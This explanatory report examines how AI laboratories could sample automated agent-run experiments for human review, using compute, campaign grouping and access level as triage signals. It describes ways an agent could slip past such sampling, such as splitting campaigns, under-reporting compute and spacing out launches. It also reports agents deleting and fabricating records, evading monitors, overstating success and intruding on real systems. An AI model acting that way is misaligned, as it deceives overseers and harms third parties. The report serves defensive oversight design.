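# Stratified and risk-weighted sampling of automated AI experiments for human review

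## Why laboratories would review a sample of automated experiments

An automated AI experiment is machine-learning research that an AI agent carries out with little human help. An agent here is a language model that can write and execute code, operate other software and work for long stretches between instructions. It may write the training script, start the job on a cluster of processors, watch for crashes and write up the results. The frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models, now run more of this work than their staff can read, so someone has to choose which part people will review.

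Stratified and risk-weighted sampling is one way to choose which automated experiments people review. The laboratory sorts its experiments into groups before anyone reads them, then selects some at random, giving those in riskier groups a higher chance of review. Because the laboratory set those chances, it can use the few experiments people review to make estimates about all of them. The technique comes from survey statistics, and financial auditors and tax authorities use related methods.

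### The volume of automated research

The most useful public figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. An automated online monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. Reuters journalist Aditya Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to a little over 21,000 decisions that month.

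A separate offline monitor reviews the records afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, Mint reports, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week go to people. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the offline monitor's rate as one to two cases per 1,000, but doesn't make clear what the 1,000 refers to.

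Fifty escalated cases a week is not much more human review than before. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), a June article on an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, put human review at Anthropic at roughly thirty summaries a week. A summary and an escalated case may not take the same amount of reading, but both numbers are in the tens. Meanwhile, the value of Claude use inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing as reported in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This is a poor measure of the number of experiments, since the sales and operations teams use Claude too, but the filing lists running experiments, processing training data and automating safety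 audits among the things Claude increasingly does there.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic's economists, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and it identified human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees are instead building tools that show them what the agents are doing, which is already an informal kind of selection.

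*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers can widen this gap because they produce more experiments, code and decisions to review in the same amount of time. According to the paper, automation might also narrow the gap. Agents leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and they can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automating routine coding could also free researchers to do more reviewing, though the paper acknowledges that a company could instead use the time to make its models more capable.

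So far, laboratories have handled the volume of agents' output mostly by having AI systems read it. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says its monitor covers about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But people still have to review what these systems flag. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of security operations centre professionals report burnout.

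Some evidence from outside the companies suggests that people review work less closely as output grows. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects and found more code with fewer human review comments per line, and far fewer still for accounts that belong to automated fleets. They expect volume to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output becomes too difficult for experts to follow. If they are right, a competent reviewer could still judge most individual experiments today, so reviewing a sample would be useful.

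### Runs, campaigns and the choice of unit

A *run* is one automated experiment with its code, settings, logs and results. A *campaign* is a set of runs that one person, one agent or a group of agents launches for a single research purpose. A *problem run* is a run that reviewers would judge, after a full review, to have broken the laboratory's rules or carried an unapproved risk. It is still a problem run if a hurried reviewer misses the problem. *Prevalence* is the share of all runs that are problem runs.

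The *sampling frame* is the list of runs from which the laboratory draws its sample. A run missing from this list cannot be sampled. A *stratum* is a group of runs that is defined before the draw and has its own sampling rate. The *inclusion probability* of a run is the known chance that it enters the sample. If a laboratory draws 200 runs at random from 20,000, each run has an inclusion probability of 1%. A *triage signal* is any recorded feature or score that the laboratory uses to raise or lower that probability, such as the compute a run consumed or the network access it had.

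The published figures are all counts of agents, decisions, transcripts or summaries rather than runs, and outsiders cannot convert one unit into another. The choice of unit determines what a reviewer can see.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, describes the difficulty in a single project. An investor used a coding agent from the software company Replit to build a prototype on top of a contacts database. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and fabricated four thousand user records. Each step was plausible on its own, and no action triggered a hard stop. Huang observes that an approval log could show forty-seven approved steps without showing where they lead.

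The same thing can happen across runs. Suppose a campaign of 400 runs is directed towards a capability the laboratory has forbidden, but each run changes one setting and looks like ordinary tuning. If reviewers draw 1% of runs at random, they will read four of the 400 on average and have a 98% chance of reading at least one, but the runs they read will look routine. Even if three of the 400 would look wrong when read alone, the chance of drawing at least one of those three is about 3%.

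Bodkin and colleagues avoid this by using the "contribution" as their unit. A contribution is a meaningful piece of research for which a person or team is accountable, and which changes the organisation's products or beliefs. It may consist of hundreds of concurrent agent runs. Their definition depends on purpose and effect, regardless of size, and is close to the definition of a campaign above.

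Reviewing a campaign of 400 runs takes longer than reviewing a single run, so the same staff can review fewer campaigns than runs. The laboratory also needs a trustworthy record of which runs belong together. If the agents write that record themselves, an agent can split one campaign into several by giving its runs different labels. Single runs are easier to list and count because each has a clear start, end and log. A workable compromise is to draw runs and show the reviewer the surrounding campaign each time, although this favours big campaigns. At a 1% draw, reviewers would almost surely see a campaign of 400 runs but would see a campaign of five runs only about one time in twenty.

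### An invented week of 20,000 runs

No laboratory appears to have published a count of its runs by risk, so this example uses invented figures. A hypothetical laboratory completes 20,000 runs a week and has enough staff to review 200 of them in full. It sorts the runs into four strata.

| Stratum | Runs per week | Share that are problem runs | Problem runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: isolated, familiar, cheap | 17,000 | 0.1% | 17 |
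| B: high compute, no outside access | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| C: network or credential access | 800 | 4% | 32 |
| D: such access plus an unfamiliar method | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| All runs | 20,000 | 0.445% | 89 |

The laboratory can see the first two columns but not the last two, which is why it needs a sample. Stratum D holds 1% of the runs and a third of the problem runs. C and D together hold 5% of the runs and 70% of the problem runs. Stratum A, where reviewers would be unlikely to look, still has 17 problem runs.

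The closest measured figures to the example's invented rates come from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Severe cases of evading a monitor appeared in around 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. For example, agents merged code without authorisation or claimed an approval that no reviewing agent had given. Those rates are several times the invented 0.445%. But a coding session is not an experiment, the sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own traffic, and a laboratory might not class every oversold result as a broken rule. The comparison therefore gives only some reassurance that the example does not exaggerate the problem.

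### Finding problem runs and counting them

The laboratory's simplest option is to draw its 200 reviews at random from the whole list. This finds an average of 0.89 problem runs a week.

The chance of finding at least one follows from a short calculation. If the prevalence is *p*, a single random review misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* reviews all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a chance *c* of at least one find, the laboratory needs that product to fall to 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms gives

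n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For a 95% chance of finding at least one problem run at a prevalence of 0.445%, *n* is about 672 reviews, or more than three weeks of the laboratory's entire capacity. With 200 reviews the chance is 59%. The formula treats the draws as independent, but drawing without repeats from a list of 20,000 only lowers 672 to about 660. It also assumes that reviewers recognise every problem run they open. If they recognise only half, the 672 becomes roughly 1,345.

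Bodkin and colleagues assume random selection and independent failures, and their table of required audits matches this formula. If 25% of contributions would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 90. Their audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of human understanding, so it makes sense that they consider high failure rates. At lower rates, they write, cues about risk become important for early detection. The invented laboratory would need 1,033 audits for the same 99% chance.

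When the formula is applied to each stratum separately, the number of random reviews needed for a 95% chance of at least one find varies widely. It is 19 in D, 74 in C, 598 in B and 2,995 in A. The reviews in A would take about fifteen weeks, even if the reviewers did nothing else.

A laboratory that only wants to find problem runs should therefore send all 200 reviews to stratum D. Its reviewers would read every run there and find 30 problem runs, about 34 times what the random draw yields. This is a very effective way to stop bad experiments, but it can't show how many problem runs the laboratory has overall, because the other 59 are in strata that nobody reviewed. The reviewers' results would be the same if those strata held 5,900. Applying D's 15% rate to all 20,000 runs would give an estimate of 3,000 problem runs, when the true number is 89.

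To estimate how many problem runs exist, a laboratory needs a sample in which every run on the list has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The random draw meets this requirement, but at this size its estimates are imprecise. Each run in the sample stands for 100 runs, so the weekly estimate can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on, and it is zero in 41% of weeks. Solving the formula for *p* shows that 200 clean reviews are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a prevalence of up to 1.5%, or about 300 problem runs. The laboratory would also be slow to notice an increase. If the prevalence doubled overnight, one week in six would still bring no finds.

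Anthropic already uses both kinds of selection in rough form. The 50 or so cases a week that reach people are the highest-priority ones, selected to find serious incidents, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is among the transcripts that the monitor never flagged. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews part of its internal traffic only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%, and that the incidents in its cyber-security evaluations fell in that part. If the sampling is random, an incident confined to one transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled, and one that runs through ten transcripts has about a 2% chance. When traffic is large, sampling at that rate can still support an estimate of how often common behaviour occurs, but it is very weak for catching rare incidents.

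Bodkin and colleagues would give auditors wide discretion to pick contributions for importance, novelty or signs that nobody reviewed them, and would reserve a portion of the audits for random or stratified selection across organisational units so that trends are meaningful. With 200 reviews, though, each review used in stratum A to improve the estimate takes one away from stratum D, where it would have had a 15% chance of finding something.

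### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence from AI laboratories indicates that agents produce more than people can read, that automated monitors check most of it, and that very few cases reach a human. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes public information on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

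METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an outside check on the pace after spending about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data in 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR guessed that the use of AI explained much of the change, and judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. The estimate of speed also does not measure how many runs have problems or how many of those reviewers catch.

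The methods for choosing a sample come from other fields. Survey statistics provides methods for stratifying, selecting items with unequal probabilities and calculating estimates from the sample. Financial auditing, tax and fraud selection, and content moderation provide experience with scarce reviewers, rare violations and people who want to avoid detection. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published work on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated research produces, and no laboratory appears to have published a full sampling design for its runs.

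The mathematics of sampling still applies to AI experiments, because it depends on how the laboratory draws the sample, not on what the items are. The practical lessons are less certain to carry over. A tax office may know from decades of audits which returns tend to hide income, but that is no evidence that runs with high compute or network access are more likely to break a laboratory's rules. The figures of 15% for stratum D and 0.1% for stratum A are both assumptions.

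## Compute spent as a signal

Clusters usually record how much computing power each run uses, which makes compute one of the easiest triage signals to collect. A laboratory can measure compute in several ways, which do not always rank runs in the same order.

### What a laboratory can measure, and when

An *accelerator-hour* is one hour of one specialised processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). A job that holds 64 GPUs for ten hours uses 640 accelerator-hours, even if the GPUs sit idle for most of that time. *Training operations* are the individual calculations that train a model. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that build general-purpose models, estimates them from the hardware as

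C = N · L · H · U

where N is the number of processors, L the duration in seconds, H their peak speed in operations per second and U the average share of that speed they achieve. *Tokens generated*, the word fragments a language model produces, measure the work of an existing model, such as the agent running the experiment. *Wall-clock time* is how long the run lasts. It is a poor guide to scale, because a job on one GPU and a job on a thousand can both take a day.

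Jobs that reserve the same number of GPU-hours can do very different amounts of computation. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports on jobs from a language-model project on an 800-GPU cluster in Japan. Median GPU utilisation was 98.4% for jobs on 17 to 32 machines and 23.4% for jobs on a single machine. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) found that utilisation on the Perlmutter supercomputer was highest in medium-sized jobs and fell to about 20% in the largest. Because utilisation varies this much with job size, and in different ways on different clusters, no single correction factor will convert GPU-hours into operations.

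Each measure has a planned value, which the laboratory knows when someone requests the processors, and an actual value, which it knows when the run ends. Sampling by planned compute lets reviewers step in before a run starts, while sampling by actual compute happens later but uses metered figures. The Commission asks companies to estimate the compute for large training runs beforehand, to within 30%, and then monitor what they use.

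Token use is harder to plan. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that one run of a coding task could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. When they asked the agents to forecast their own token use, the forecasts were systematically too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most.

### Selection in proportion to compute

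Financial auditors use *monetary-unit sampling* to give large items a higher chance of selection. The auditor draws individual dollars from an account and examines the invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. According to HighBond's audit software guide, *Monetary unit sampling*, a $1,000 amount is four times as likely to be selected as a $250 amount.

A laboratory can do the same with accelerator-hours. Suppose the 20,000 runs of the hypothetical week use 1,000,000 hours in total, and reviewers can still read 200 runs.

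1. List the runs and keep a running total of their hours. If the first three use 5, 400 and 100 hours, they occupy hours 1–5, 6–405 and 406–505.
2. Divide the total by the number of reviews. The result, 5,000 hours, is the sampling interval.
3. Pick a random starting point between 1 and 5,000, say 312.
4. Select hours 312, 5,312, 10,312 and so on, and review the run that contains each one. Hour 312 falls in the second run.

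A run of *x* hours therefore has an inclusion probability of *x*/5,000, up to a maximum of 1. A 5-hour run has a 0.1% chance of entering the sample, and a 5,000-hour run is certain to enter it because any 5,000 consecutive hours contain exactly one selected hour.

With an interval of 5,000 hours, a 20,000-hour run would contain four selected hours and use up four of the 200 selections. To avoid selecting the same run more than once, the laboratory can review every run at or above the interval and calculate a new interval for the rest. If 20 such runs hold 600,000 hours, the other 180 selections are drawn from the remaining 400,000 hours, and the interval falls to 2,222 hours. Runs between 2,222 and 5,000 hours are now certain to be reviewed too, so the laboratory repeats the step until no remaining run reaches the interval.

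The order of the list also matters. Australia's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* tells auditors to check that the interval does not match a pattern in the list. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial* describes an alternative, which is to draw one random unit from each block of 5,000. This keeps the selections from lining up with a pattern, but a 5,000-hour run that lies half in one block and half in the next now has a one in four chance of being missed by both draws.

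The table applies the fixed interval to the four strata. The hours per run are invented, and for simplicity every run in a stratum uses the same amount.

| Stratum | Runs | Hours per run | Inclusion probability | Expected reviews | Expected problem runs found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: isolated, familiar, cheap | 17,000 | 5 | 0.1% | 17 | 0.02 |
| B: high compute, no outside access | 2,000 | 400 | 8% | 160 | 0.80 |
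| C: network or credential access | 800 | 100 | 2% | 16 | 0.64 |
| D: such access plus an unfamiliar method | 200 | 175 | 3.5% | 7 | 1.05 |
| All runs | 20,000 | 50 (mean) | 1% (mean) | 200 | 2.51 |

Reviewers would find 2.5 problem runs a week on average, compared with 0.89 with a simple random draw. The improvement depends on the assumption that runs in strata C and D use more compute than average. If they used 5 hours each and stratum B used the difference, reviewers would find about one a week, hardly more than with the random draw.

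According to the AUASB standard, monetary-unit sampling leads to a conclusion in money. Sampling runs by compute hours likewise leads to a conclusion in hours. The unweighted share of problem runs among the 200 selections therefore estimates the share of compute used by problem runs, which is 1.25% in the example. The prevalence, or the share of all runs that are problem runs, is 0.445%, and estimating it requires the design weights explained in "Drawing runs with unequal chances and estimating the whole".

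### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons to use training compute in regulation: it tracks capability, developers can estimate it in advance, outsiders can verify it, and it tracks cost.

All four apply to some extent inside a laboratory. The scheduler, the software that assigns processors to jobs, logs how many each job holds and for how long. If an agent can't alter those logs, it can't make a job look smaller by describing it differently, as it could in a written statement of purpose. Erben and colleagues also suggest calculating training compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the size of the model, and investigating large discrepancies. If a run holds 1,000 accelerator-hours for a training job that should need 100, a reviewer can ask what the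 other 900 were for.

Compute is also concentrated in a small share of jobs. In the Japanese project, jobs on 17 or more machines were 3.3% of all jobs and used 73.3% of GPU time, while single-machine jobs were 76.9% of jobs and used 1.8%. Reviewing a small share of jobs can therefore cover most of a laboratory's compute, including the large training runs that are most likely to produce a more capable model.

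### The case against compute

This concentration becomes a weakness when the dangerous runs use little compute. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that evaluation jobs, which test models, were the majority of jobs in one cluster but used 0.8% of resources. Sampling in proportion to compute would give them one or two of 200 reviews. Yet the Anthropic incidents that Diario TI described took place in cyber-security evaluations. Evaluations in which agents work for hours may use a larger share of compute today than those jobs did, but that share could still be a poor measure of their risk.

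Monetary-unit sampling works well partly because an item's recorded value limits the damage it can do: an invoice recorded at $250 cannot inflate the accounts by more than $250. The compute spent on a run sets no such limit, and a 5-hour run could delete a database, leak a password or remove a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning, the further training that can change a finished model's behaviour, typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

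An agent can also split a large project into small runs. If a 5,000-hour project becomes 1,000 runs of 5 hours, a rule that sends every run above 1,000 hours to review will miss all of them. Proportional selection works better because the expected number of selections is still one. The draw is certain to include one of the runs if they are adjacent in the list, and has about a 63% chance of doing so if they are scattered at random. However, the reviewer then reads only a thousandth of the project, and that run may look harmless on its own.

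Finally, an hour of training is not equivalent to an hour of inference (running a finished model). Training makes a lasting change to a model, while inference produces text and, when the model is an agent, actions. An experiment that calls a model hosted elsewhere may generate millions of tokens while its own job record shows almost no accelerator-hours. Selecting runs by token count instead would send reviewers many in which an agent had merely got stuck. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive attempts at a task were no more accurate than mid-priced ones and involved more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

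### What the debate on compute thresholds adds

Regulators have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so the debate over their thresholds is useful evidence on how well compute indicates risk. A Biden administration order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, though the developer can contest this.

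In 2024 the researcher Sara Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year, provided governments use them well. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found no consensus and identified a third group of researchers, who would combine compute with more direct measures of risk.

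Work since then has mostly moved towards that third group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone, partly because compute does not reflect how people distribute and adopt a model. Erben and colleagues still consider it the best measure before deployment, but only for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They acknowledge that its link to capability has weakened and that it does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) concludes that training compute is useful for a first screening but insufficient by itself. It also concludes that none of the EU, US or UK regimes attaches obligations to inference.

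This evidence supports using compute alongside other signals, but it transfers only partly to individual runs. The regulatory debate is about what a model can do, while a laboratory choosing runs to review wants to know whether an agent broke a rule. The amounts of compute are also very different. One of the Commission's worked examples assumes a GPU with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 50% of that peak. At that rate, the 1,000,000 accelerator-hours the invented laboratory uses in a week come to about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the EU threshold.

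The Commission's accounting rules would also be a poor basis for sampling. Developers don't have to count compute spent on evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A laboratory that reused its regulatory figures would record zero compute for many of the runs it needs to sample.

### Runs recorded too low

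Monetary-unit sampling rarely selects items that the accounts record too low. A $100,000 debt entered as $1,000 has a hundredth of the chance of selection it should have. Even when an auditor finds an understatement, the software described in HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample* leaves it out of the upper error limit, which is the estimate of total error after an allowance for sampling risk. Auditors usually test zero balances separately, partly to look for omitted transactions, according to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*. The method is therefore best suited to accounts where the main worry is overstatement.

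The main worry with compute is under-reporting, because anyone who wants to hide a run has a reason to make it look small. A 500-hour run recorded at 5 hours has a 0.1% chance of review instead of 10%. Metering by the cluster prevents simple misreporting but misses jobs run elsewhere, such as on a separate cloud account. It can also miss work done inside another job. Konishi and colleagues found that single-machine jobs spent 69.2% of their time with GPU utilisation below 20%. An agent that used this spare capacity for other work would not increase the job's metered hours.

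Reviewing more runs in proportion to recorded hours would do little about this. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US audit standard, warns that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a misstatement, for example because the procedure does not suit its objective. The laboratory needs to compare the job list with independent records, such as cloud bills and processor telemetry. It also needs a random floor, a minimum inclusion probability for every run, so that runs with few or no recorded hours can still be sampled.

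### Campaign totals and overruns

A laboratory can make compute a more informative signal by adding it up across each campaign or by comparing planned with actual use, two methods that address different problems.

If each of the 400 ordinary-looking runs in the earlier campaign uses 5 hours, the campaign has a 40% chance of selection as a single unit of 2,000 hours. If the laboratory draws runs separately, the chance of selecting at least one is between 33% and 40%, depending on their order in the list. Adding up the compute therefore makes little difference to whether a reviewer sees the campaign, but it lets the reviewer open the whole campaign instead of a single run. Adding up the compute matters much more under a fixed cut-off of 1,000 hours, because the total exceeds the cut-off and no single run comes close.

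The laboratory first has to work out which runs belong together. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021), which analysed a cluster at Canada's Vector Institute, looked for batches of single-GPU jobs that the same user submitted within 60 seconds. Seven of the 11 frequent users its researchers interviewed said that more than half of their jobs were repetitive training of this kind. This rule does not rely on agents to label their campaigns honestly, but an agent could evade it by spacing out its launches. Shared code, data and starting models would be harder to disguise. The compute total should also include failed and discarded runs. Similarly, if a developer generates 100 samples of non-public synthetic training data and keeps ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100.

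Comparing planned with actual compute is more useful for finding a single run that does something unexpected. If a run planned for 5 hours uses 50, its total compute still gives it only a 1% chance of selection, but the tenfold overrun sets it apart from thousands of other small runs. The agent may have taken on work that nobody approved, or it may have been stuck in a loop.

Using less compute than planned usually has an ordinary explanation. In the Japanese project, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU time, because researchers commonly set a high maximum number of training steps and stop when the model no longer improves. Overruns are more informative, but only if the plan was realistic. Agents tend to underestimate their own token use, so a laboratory that relied on their forecasts would see constant overruns.

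Past measurements make a better baseline. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that repeated runs with identical instructions differed by a factor of 1.34 in tokens. One cheap trial run predicted the cost of the same task under other instructions and settings with a typical error of 36%, versus 161% without any measurement. A tenfold overrun would stand out against that baseline, but Bai and colleagues observed 30-fold differences, which suggests that some harmless runs would stand out too. Both studies measured tokens in coding tasks, and neither tested whether overruns predict broken rules.

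An agent could also request 500 hours for a 5-hour job, which would leave room for unapproved work. The laboratory can discourage this by basing selection on planned or actual hours, whichever is larger, so that a padded request raises the chance of review.

Campaign totals are the better basis for the proportional draw because they show the full size of a large project. Overruns work better as a separate flag, which the laboratory can combine with other signals when it forms strata. Neither would help much with an agent that spends its planned 5 hours copying credentials to an outside server. Its chance of review would still be 0.1% unless the laboratory also considered its network access.

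## Tool access and network reach as a signal

A run's access is the set of systems it can read, change or contact. Access mostly determines how much harm a run could do if something went wrong. An agent that writes a faulty delete command inside a sandbox (a computing environment closed off from other systems) loses some scratch files. The Replit agent in Huang's account could do lasting damage because it had write access to the contacts database.

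For agents in general, Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes between the underlying language model, which determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the agent's tools, which determine whether that tendency leads to harmful actions. Other triage signals, such as an unfamiliar method or a large compute overrun, mostly indicate how likely trouble is.

The two overlap somewhat. An agent that browses the open web is more likely to encounter prompt injections, instructions that someone planted in a page to hijack the agent. In a run with more permissions, the agent also has more rules it can break.

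### Likelihood multiplied by harm

For any group of runs, the expected harm per run is

expected harm = share that are problem runs × average harm of a problem run

The table applies this to the invented week. The assumed harm from a problem run is 1 unit in stratum A, 2 in stratum B and 50 in strata C and D, where runs have network or credential access.

| Stratum | Problem runs | Harm per problem run | Expected harm per run | Total expected harm |
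|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: isolated, familiar, cheap | 17 | 1 | 0.001 | 17 |
| B: high compute, no outside access | 10 | 2 | 0.01 | 20 |
| C: network or credential access | 32 | 50 | 2 | 1,600 |
| D: such access plus an unfamiliar method | 30 | 50 | 7.5 | 1,500 |
| All runs | 89 | 35 (mean) | 0.16 (mean) | 3,137 |

Strata C and D contain 70% of the problem runs but 99% of the expected harm. The figure of 50 is a guess, but halving it would only lower their share of the expected harm to 98%.

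Adding likelihood and harm would rank runs differently from multiplying them. If a laboratory scores both from 1 to 10, a run with a likelihood of 9 and a harm of 1 has the same sum as a run with 5 for each, but the products are 9 and 25. Even the products can mislead, because a harm score of 5 does not necessarily mean five times as much harm as a score of 1. The laboratory should first estimate how much harm each level of access could cause, then multiply that estimate by the likelihood.

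### A six-level access scale

A laboratory could apply the following scale to every run.

| Level | What the run can do | Records that establish it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read approved data in an isolated environment | Sandbox settings, the list of attached storage, and a test that outside connections fail |
| 2 | Write to storage that other runs or people use | Storage permissions and write logs |
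| 3 | Use internal credentials, such as passwords or access tokens | Logs from the system that issues credentials, and sign-in logs from internal services |
| 4 | Send traffic to outside networks | Firewall, proxy and domain-lookup logs |
| 5 | Take irreversible or outward-facing actions, such as deleting data that has no backup, sending email or publishing software | Deletion and backup logs, and records from the email or publishing service |
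| 6 | Start other agents or alter a model's training | Scheduler logs that link each job to the one that started it, and change histories for training code, data and models |

Each run gets the highest level it reaches. The laboratory should also record each level as a separate yes-or-no field, because a run can reach a high level without having the abilities that define the lower ones. For example, a run that alters training may have no outside network access.

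The nearest published equivalent is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It distinguishes agents that can use only sandboxed tools from those that can reach internal or external systems, and read access from write access. It treats autonomy, or how far an agent decides its own steps, separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies the isolation of test environments along three axes: the tools a model can use, the machine it runs on and the network. A run can be well isolated on one axis and poorly isolated on another, which is a further reason to keep separate fields.

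The order of the top levels is debatable. Starting other agents ranks high because an isolated agent that can start a networked one has network reach in practice. A laboratory whose agents can only start helpers with equal or less access could reasonably rank this ability lower. Altering training ranks high because the change can affect every later run that uses the model.

The scale also underrates runs whose results cause harm. Fabricated safety test results from an isolated run could lead people to release a dangerous model, yet the scale would put that run at level 1.

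### Access granted, used and possible

*Granted access* is what a run's permissions and settings are supposed to allow. *Used access* is what the run actually did. *Possible access* is what the run could have done in its real environment, including anything left open by mistake.

Granted access is the easiest kind to determine before a run starts. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code without running the agent. Inspecting code can reveal that an agent has a web browser, but it may not reveal that someone left a firewall open.

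Logs show which access an agent actually used. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers record the actions an agent attempted and completed with each tool, and how it gained access, for example through a user's credentials or an account it created itself. Attempted actions matter for sampling because a blocked connection, though harmless, shows that the agent tried to exceed its permissions. The means of access also matters, since an account the agent created will not appear on any list of permissions the laboratory granted.

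Possible access is the hardest to establish because someone has to test the environment. In one experiment, AISI blocked an agent called OpenClaw from external networks, allowing only internal proxies to language models, then asked it to explore its surroundings. The agent identified the organisation, inferred the operator's full name and mapped part of the cloud infrastructure. Some clues came from domain names in network settings and security certificates. Nobody had deliberately given the agent this information, and a check of outbound traffic would not have shown that it was available.

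Before a run starts, the laboratory should rank it by possible access, estimated as the higher of what the permissions allow and what tests have found. After the run, the access it actually used is a better guide to the harm it may have done, provided the logs are complete. A mismatch between possible and used access is also a signal. If a run listed as isolated contacted an outside server, either the agent broke out or the list is wrong, and someone should review the run whatever its other scores.

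### The misconfigured evaluations of 2026

Models can have more access than they were granted, as happened in Anthropic's cyber-security evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes evaluations that asked Claude models to break into fictional targets and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the environments knew. The models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

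Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs, six of which were involved. A random draw of 1% would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six. Sampling by granted access would have done worse, because the records placed the runs in a sealed environment. At the 0.1% rate that the compute-based draw gave stratum A, the chance would have been 0.6%. The runs' network traffic would have been a much stronger signal, since a sealed evaluation should not contact the public internet.

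The July review covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it relied on an AI agent to search for them. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that this search had missed some transcripts of runs that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. The sampling frame was incomplete because inclusion depended on a mistaken belief about which runs had access.

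Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber-security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, about 2% of the total but still far too many for people to read. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. A web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent connected to it, and a connection made inside a script may leave no address in the transcript. Network logs, where they exist, avoid both problems.

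Anthropic also changed its explanation of the models' behaviour. In July it said they attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. By September it thought the models had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact. These would have missed the incident it found most concerning, because the model's claim to be in a simulation misled the monitor. Monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught these behaviours. This is a strong argument for basing the access level used in triage on records that do not depend on what the agent writes.

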